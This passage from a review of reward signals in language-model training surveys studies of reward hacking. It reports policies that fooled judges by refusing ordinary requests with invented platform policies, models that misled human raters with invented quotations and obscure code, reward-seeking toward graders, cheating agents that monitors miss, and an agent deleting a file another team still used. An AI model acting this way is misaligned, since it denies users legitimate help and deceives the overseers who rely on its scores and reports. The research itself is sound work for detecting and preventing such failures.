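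The experiment was an unusually hard test for the PRMs. The policy was small and could hardly ever solve the few training problems, so it had little to gain from trying. An answer checker would also have given it almost nothing to learn from. Step scores had helped on the easier problems of the *Math-Shepherd* experiment, but training with a PRM can fail on easy problems too. Gupta and Joshi cite a 1.5-billion-parameter policy whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM's score served as the reward for the whole solution.

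### Learned judges: refusals that earn top marks

Learned judges can also approve responses that attempt nothing, even though a judge reads the whole response and can take the request into account. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto such responses.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a stranger habit with general requests, such as essays and advice. Their trusted judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others learned to imitate the trusted judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores, and had the trusted judge score the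 policies' responses.

Training with judges that gave a score directly led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned close to 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the trusted judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Adding rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request made the judge slightly more accurate, but neither the rubrics nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the hacking.

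Policies trained with the reasoning judges appeared to do much better. The trusted judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly reached high levels. But when the researchers read roughly 100 responses from the best of these policies, based on Llama 3.1, they found it was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it cited a platform policy against such writing, made up the policy's text, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trusted judge kept approving these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

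The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the refusing policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard v2, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general requests. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well.

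The results depended heavily on how the small judge learned to reason. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without imitating the trusted judge's reasoning, the policies fooled only the small judges and lost the trusted judge's approval. The difference probably arises because a small judge that copies a large judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge can also fool the large one. Raychev and colleagues also used GRPO to train their reasoning judges, which may help explain why those judges trained worse story writers.

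These results weaken a common test for reward hacking. Huang and colleagues detected that their answer checker was being gamed because its rewards rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. In this experiment the two scores rose together, because the policy was fooling both judges. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence of good writing unless someone has read the responses. This caveat applies to the creative-writing gains in the Qwen study of judges' reasons, although nothing suggests that its policies used the same trick.

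### Persuading people

Before language models became common judges, the same concern applied to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People then judged whether each response was correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training made them accept wrong responses much more often:

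| Task | Reward in training | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions | General preference model | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the responses more accurate. On the story questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and often passed the three to five tests that a reviewer had time to write. The models learned these programming habits from a weak outcome verifier, not a preference model. The verifier used two easy tests, which the researchers chose because their reviewers checked programs in much the same way.

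A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious problems with the story task. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The code also cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. When the critics gave the full story to both the policy and the general preference model, and switched to a newer policy that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared.

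The cuts don't explain everything, because the hacking also disappeared when the critics reinstated the cuts but kept the newer policy, with accuracy staying close to chance. The critics retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerated the effect.

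As a control in the original study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less. On the story questions, people found many of the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, because the models had learned to choose the right answer without learning to argue for it.

In several of these experiments, the policy had little chance of earning the reward in the intended way. The AIME problems were too hard for Tiwari's policy, most of Wen's story questions had lost the passage that answered them, and most of the label lists came from the harder puzzles. Policies may be more likely to learn such behavior when the task is too hard for them. But Liu's policy learned to refuse even to write a short essay about good habits, which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can do.

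### Do models learn to think about the grader?

A policy could learn every habit described so far without representing a grader at all, because training makes high-scoring text more likely whatever the reason for the score. But it could also learn to work out what its grader wants and provide that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, as Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains with four examples:

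| | Does what the designer intended | Does something else that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about what earns reward** | Sees that it could fake the test results, expects a grader to notice, and writes a proper program | Sees that it could fake the test results, expects to be rewarded, and does it |
| **Doesn't** | Writes a proper program | A game-playing boat goes round in circles, hitting the same targets for points |

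The top-left case is the hardest to detect because the model behaves exactly as the designer wanted. It would show up only if the model came to expect the grader to reward something else.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their grader. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or the developer prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may not believe claims made there, as OpenAI notes in its account of the study.

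The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. If they mentioned only that the grader likes double quotation marks, a model might infer that users like them too and use them for that reason. The documents also described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't simply imitate the behavior described.

If $R_1$ is how often a model does something when it believes the grader wants it, and $R_2$ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the grader wants the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

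$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

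| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise only slightly more often after reading documents that said the grader wanted the task finished. When the documents said the grader wanted honesty, it almost never broke its promise, even though they also said that leadership wanted the opposite.

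A broader test used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader over users or leadership more often as training progressed, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that it hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

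Reward hacking and reward-seeking may reinforce each other. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These findings don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the saved versions had no safety training. The study also doesn't compare kinds of grader, so it can't show whether answer checkers, PRMs or judges produce more reward-seeking, but the problem matters for all three. A reward-seeking policy might write valid derivations for a grader that checks each step and write something else when it predicts that nobody is checking. Its written reasoning wouldn't always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some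 in which the model wrote nothing about grading.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. OpenAI's run may have been longer or used graders that were easier to model, but neither experiment tests those explanations.

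Some evidence suggests that the length of training matters in the OLMo family. Helff's team found no shortcuts in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and a few in OLMo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, OLMo 3.1 also mentions that it may be under evaluation about twice as often as OLMo 3. A model must consider being graded to be a reward-seeker, though it can suspect an evaluation without trying to please the grader. OLMo 3.1 would therefore be a natural next model for repeating the experiment.

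## Whether graders stay reliable as models get stronger

Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 can't show whether greater capability or longer optimization against the graders led to the extra shortcuts. Claims that graders fail as models improve often run together three different changes:

- a stronger policy writes the solutions while the grader stays the same;
- the grader becomes stronger too;
- training or selection pushes harder for a high score from the same grader.

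A grader can cope well with one of these changes and badly with another.

### A stronger policy and the same judge

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a fixed judge grades solutions from weaker and stronger models. Fifteen models, from one with 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, served as both solvers and judges. The 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and language reasoning all had known answers, which the judges didn't see. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then marked the solution correct or incorrect.

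On the mathematics problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three areas. Two judges trained to reason at length also missed more errors when the solver was stronger.

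Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic slips or gave no final answer. Strong solvers were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. When another model reviewed 98,782 wrong solutions, it found fewer surface errors in those from stronger solvers.

A developer could easily overlook this decline. In the table, only the two catch rates are measured. The other figures are invented, including the share of right answers the judge accepts, which is 90% for the weak policy and 95% for the strong one. $J$ is again 1 minus the sum of the false-accept and false-reject rates.

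| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 32% | 83% |
| **Accepted answers that are right** | **65%** | **82%** |
| **$J$** | **0.58** | **0.12** |

The judge's rewards separate right answers from wrong ones about a fifth as well with the strong policy as with the weaker one. Its acceptances look more trustworthy with the strong policy only because that policy makes fewer mistakes. Judging also helped the strongest solvers much less. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-9B's deficit to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, but the gains were much smaller for the strongest solvers. With those solvers, GPT-4o also had less of an advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge.

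How often judges rejected correct answers depended more on the problem than on the solver. Gupta and Joshi cite false-reject rates from this study of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Judges often solve the problem and compare answers, so a judge that solves it incorrectly will reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejects contained such a mistake. In training, such a judge would withhold rewards on problems that the policy can solve but the judge can't.

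This strategy can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, those where the solver chose the same wrong option. Its average accuracy on right and wrong answers is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The solvers in this study were not trained against the judges, so the results show only the effect of stronger solutions. Training usually makes solutions stronger and optimizes them against the grader at the same time, as in PRIME, where a frozen process reward model lost accuracy on the policy's solutions.

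### A stronger judge

Judges might keep up with stronger policies if they improve too. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was close to linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at around 65%. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged almost equally well. On the easiest problems, models that solved nearly everything could still differ by 10 points as judges. Judges with similar verdict scores can also differ in their reasoning. For example, o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3 gave much better reasons.

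Developers can also get better results from an existing judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that using a finer scoring scale, repeating each evaluation and splitting the criteria improved selection among long agent runs. Repetition has limits because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, a judge's repeated verdicts on the same solution aren't independent.

A judge that is better at selection must also stay reliable when a model is trained against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the trusted grader.

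Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
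| New credits that were wrong, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score of the medical policy | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

The rise under the weak judge could have happened without the policy getting better at fooling it, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits when real improvement slows. But by step 450, the medical policy had also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, so further training was doing harm.

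Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies and the original smaller one all started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies exploited the judge no more than the small one did. This differs from Zhou's result, probably because the judge's errors took little skill to trigger. The judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or only covered the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportions of each type, and the mix of errors hardly changed during training.

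The study compares two fixed judges, with one run for each combination of judge and subject. Its results support starting with a better judge, but don't show what happens when the judge improves during training. Yang and colleagues warn that if policies and evaluators develop together, they may adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stalls.

### A better judge with a bad rubric

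A judge that applies a rubric accurately can still reward worse responses. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the trained policy and the original model. The panel picked the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but picked the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they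 met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The panel's verdicts without a rubric can also be wrong, and they may partly reflect a bias toward short answers. This policy's score improved on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, though most of the weight in that benchmark also goes to criteria that reward including things. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss. Using a better judge roughly halved the fall in overall medical quality compared with the weak judge, but the better judge could still apply only the criteria written in the rubric.

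The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a better judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows while the policy is learning to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judges' rewards kept rising until about the end of training, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The method doesn't conflict with the proof by Moya and colleagues that false accepts can't be detected from a training record, because it adds information about how the policy interprets the rubric.

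### More optimization against the same grader

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a learned grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large "gold" preference model in place of human judges, trained smaller preference models on its choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

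They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward followed these curves, for best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning respectively:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the grader's errors eat into them. The two methods have different values of both. For best-of-$n$ selection, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve can be expressed in numbers of samples. Here is an example with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

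| Samples to choose from | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The small model's own score would rise all the way down the table. With larger graders, the gold reward peaked higher. Larger policies gained less from optimization but over-optimized about as much as smaller ones, which fits the similar curves for Mahmoud's three policy sizes. The graders were preference models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the formulas are a historical starting point and may not describe a modern judge or an answer checker.

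For a grader that only accepts or rejects, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a simple bound. If the grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong solutions, then with $N$ samples the success rate falls short of what it would be without false accepts by at most $Nf$. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the grader accepts 90% of right solutions, and the system submits one accepted solution at random:

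| Samples | Success with no false accepts | Success with 0.1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% |

With ten samples, the two graders would be indistinguishable. With more samples, one approaches 100% while the other levels off at 90%. The second grader's limit would be 47% on a problem that the policy solves only once in 1,000 attempts.

Many graders give a score, so a developer with plenty of samples can set a stricter bar. Florian Dorner and colleagues analysed this case in *ROC-n-Reroll* (2025). A grader's ROC curve shows the share of right solutions it accepts, $T$, against the share of wrong ones, $F$, as the bar moves. More samples allow a higher bar, until only the very highest scores pass. For a given policy, a higher ratio $T/F$ means that more of the accepted solutions are right, so the limit depends on that ratio where $F$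 is close to zero. Here are two invented graders, for a policy that is right 20% of the time:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bar: right and wrong solutions accepted | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 67% | 67% |
| Strict bar: right and wrong solutions accepted | 5% and 0.1% | 0.05% and 0.1% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 93% | 11% |

Grader B gives its highest scores to a few wrong solutions. An ordinary accuracy test would rate the two graders as equal, which is why, as Gupta and Joshi explain, measurements made with little computation can't predict the limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the outcome depends not only on the ROC curve but also on how well the policy's samples cover good solutions.

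These results concern selection, where the policy doesn't change, so rare false accepts stay rare. Training changes the policy and can make them common, as happened with the "python" trigger that Egashira and colleagues planted.

### How answer checkers age

A rule that compares a number with a correct reference works the same way throughout training, and a stronger model can't sway it by writing more persuasive solutions. But as the model gets stronger, which of the checker's existing faults matter changes.

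Wrong reference answers, for example, account for a larger share of a checker's rejections as the policy improves. Suppose 2% of the references are wrong and no answer happens to match a wrong one. If the policy solves 60% of problems, about 3% of the answers the checker rejects are actually right. If it solves 98%, about half of them are. Most of these errors do little harm, because the checker rejects every rollout in the problem's group and they all get the same reward. But if a single rollout makes the mistake that matches the wrong reference, training strongly reinforces that mistake.

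Program tests have gaps, and an attacker can find more of them by making more attempts. Gupta and Joshi report an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. With one attempt per task, the attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 18.4% of the sampled tasks. Repeated attempts against the same tests raised this to 28.5%. Tool-use environments have similar weaknesses. On one set of tasks graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

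A fixed audit may therefore understate how often a grader will accept wrong work from a stronger policy. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### How often current models cheat

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

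OpenAI's flagship had the lowest rate, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more. But the models also differ in how their developers trained them, so the tracker doesn't isolate the effect of capability. It tests finished models, so it can't show which graders they exploited in training or whether those graders became less reliable. It also doesn't check for flawed reasoning behind right answers, which even the leading models of 2025 produced on problems chosen to elicit it.

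The test also counts some failures that are worth preventing but have little to do with getting a grader to accept a wrong answer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and flagged anything that broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With about 475 runs per model, these differences could be due to chance, so there is no clear trend across the three versions. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, and not on capability alone.

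AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A monitor is a kind of judge, and Zhou's judges missed more errors as the solvers improved. The measured rate of cheating could therefore stay constant while the true rate rises.

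### Is checking easier than solving?

The main reason for optimism about graders is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Zhou and colleagues discuss this argument, citing a 2025 essay by Jason Wei. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If reasoning were generally like this, a grader could reliably judge a policy that was much better than it at solving problems.

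Factoring works so well because multiplying the factors shows whether the answer is right. A competition answer such as 809 can't be checked this way, so a judge without a reference has to solve the problem or follow the whole derivation. Zhou's judges often solved the problem, which made checking no easier than solving. On *JudgeBench*, GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but the reverse was true for programming. Some frontier models in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* also failed to mark down flawed reasoning on problems they could solve almost perfectly.

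Optimization weakens the argument further, because training and selection favour the wrong solutions that the grader misses. Most wrong solutions may be easy to spot, but a reliable grader has to recognize these too, which is much harder than checking an average attempt. Even perfect checking wouldn't have fixed Mahmoud's rubrics, because the criteria themselves were flawed.

The argument is strongest for exact checks. Lean's kernel can check a proof without being able to find one, and an answer checker only has to compare the model's answer with a reference answer because someone has already solved the problem. Reference answers become harder to supply as policies improve. If no person has solved a problem, either a model has to supply the reference answer or the solution has to come with a proof that a program can check.

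## Combining graders and using their disagreement

A developer who doesn't trust any single grader can combine two or more. This helps if each catches mistakes the others miss, but a badly matched combination can give a worse reward than the best grader alone.

### Rechecking the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, an arrangement called a *cascade*. *TinyV* does the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 159,000 answers, half of them correct. The model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". A version that wrote an analysis first was too slow for training.

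The rechecks matter most early in training. At that stage, the rules graded every rollout as wrong for half of the problems, so those problems provided no training signal. When larger models regraded the same rollouts, the share of problems with no correct rollout was 35%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | Rules, then TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | Rules, then TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
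| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| **Average** | **51.8%** | **54.5%** | **57.2%** | **60.0%** |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, with 6% more training time. HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, accounts for 2.5 of the 2.6 points for the first model and 1.6 of the 2.8 for the second. The training problems were also chosen from those where the rules had rejected right answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection of problems.

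A cascade can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so it keeps the rules' false accepts and adds the model's. Here is what would happen with the two checkers Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 if their errors were independent. $J$ is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| An answer earns the reward if | False accepts | False rejects | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rules accept it | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
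| the model accepts it | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| either accepts it (a cascade) | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.65 |
| both accept it | 0% | 24.9% | 0.75 |

Both combinations are worse than the rules alone. The cascade would raise $J$ only if the model accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers and stayed below that rate during training. The policy that learned to submit a single brace exploited the second stage of a cascade.

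### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai and colleagues also have a small language model recheck rejected answers, but use its verdicts to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and reject 600. If the model rechecks 100 of the rejected answers and finds eight correct, then about 48 of the 600 are correct. The rules have therefore rejected about 48 of 448 correct answers, or 10.7%.

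Two corrections have been proposed. The *backward* correction replaces each reward $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r - a)/J$, where $a$ is the false-accept rate. For the language model in the table, an accepted answer earns +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. These rewards are correct on average, but about one right answer in six still gets −0.67. The gap between the two rewards is $1/J$, so a poor grader, which has a small $J$, produces large and erratic rewards.

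The *forward* correction needs only the false-reject rate, $b$. It reweights the updates so that their average direction is the one a perfect grader would give. One set of weights that does this is $b$ for an accepted answer and $-(1-b)$ for a rejected one. The average weights for right and wrong answers are then

$$(1-b)\,b - b\,(1-b) = 0, \qquad a\,b - (1-a)(1-b) = -J$$

On average, these updates leave right answers alone and make wrong ones less likely, without dividing by $J$. Both corrections beat uncorrected training, and training with the forward correction was faster and remained stable at higher noise levels.

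The estimate depends on the accuracy of the model that does the rechecking. With a model that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, the estimated false-reject rate in the example would be about 36% instead of 10.7%. Wrong rejections can also cluster on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the rules reject every right answer to one problem, a cascade can identify which rollouts deserved a reward, but an average correction can't. Correcting for false accepts is harder, and Moya and colleagues' method needs independent audits of accepted responses.

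### Combining the answer with the reasoning

When an answer checker and a step grader disagree, both may be working as intended, so the designer has to decide what reward the solution should get.

Suppose a policy writes four solutions, one for each combination of right or wrong answer and sound or flawed reasoning. The step grader scores them 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, in the order of the columns below. The table shows the GRPO advantage each would get:

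| Rule | Right, sound | Right, flawed | Wrong, sound | Wrong, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Steps only | +1.26 | −0.63 | +0.63 | −1.26 |
| Add the two scores | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Multiply them | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Right answers earn 1, wrong ones half their step score | +0.96 | +0.96 | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Use step scores only if every answer is wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
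| Remove solutions on which the scores conflict | +1.00 | none | none | −1.00 |

**Adding** the scores produces a full ranking, but the order of the middle two depends on the weights. If the step score counted more than 2.5 times as much as the answer score, the wrong answer with sound reasoning would rank above the right answer with flawed reasoning.

**Multiplying** the scores gives a wrong answer zero reward, however good its reasoning. This discourages the flawed correct solution only if that solution's step score is below one third, and it provides no signal when every answer is wrong. The Qwen and DeepSeek teams multiplied scores when they rewarded judges for both their verdicts and their reasons. In their work on miracle steps, Mang and colleagues avoided having to combine separate scores by using one rubric for both the answer and the reasoning.

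**Removing solutions on which the graders disagree** avoids rewarding those that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but doesn't discourage them. It also discards valid solutions that the step grader misjudges. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes flaws into account when optimizing the policy, and reports more right answers and more reliable reasoning without longer responses.

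Adding scores is less crude when each score applies only to the text it describes. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on logic problems in which a statement is true, false or undecidable from the premises. The model argues for each possibility in turn. It writes Lean proofs for the first two, but Lean can't check the argument that a statement is undecidable. Every token gets an advantage based mainly on the final answer, and the tokens of each argument get a second advantage based on that argument. A sound argument can therefore be rewarded even when the final answer is wrong, without raising the reward for the rest of the response. Average gains over the best alternatives ranged from 1.8% to 6.4% across three models. These gains don't come from the reward alone, because the full method also lets the model repair failed proofs at test time.

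### Using a step grader only when every answer is wrong

In Agrawal, Liu and Huang's *VeriGate* (2026), the answer checker grades every group first. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, the algorithm does nothing. If every answer is wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and each step's value is the sum of its own score and all later ones. The algorithm then normalizes these values across the group.

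The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checks, with a variant called Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| PRM's score for the whole solution, always | 10.0% |
| PRM's score for the whole solution, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| PRM's step scores, always | 21.7% |
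| PRM's step scores, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups mattered far more than how the update used its scores. The gain over ordinary GRPO was 3.0 points, or 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The paper's figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. One test, the AMC, accounted for 2.1 of the 3.0 points, and Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the improvement without a PRM.

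The PRM is needed more often on hard data, where it is also less reliable. Before training, every answer was wrong on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of the problems in a harder collection. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder collection, where many right solutions got low scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that shifts or rescales every score for a problem in the same way gains no reward, because the normalization cancels it. A trick used in only some of the rollouts can still be rewarded. Summing the scores from each step onward also favours long solutions. If scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of a ten-step solution that scores 0.5 at every step gets 5.0, while the first step of a four-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step gets 3.6.

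On very hard problems, the policy trained only on the PRM's whole-solution score got 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's policy got 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs, so it had adapted less to a single grader. But both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time.

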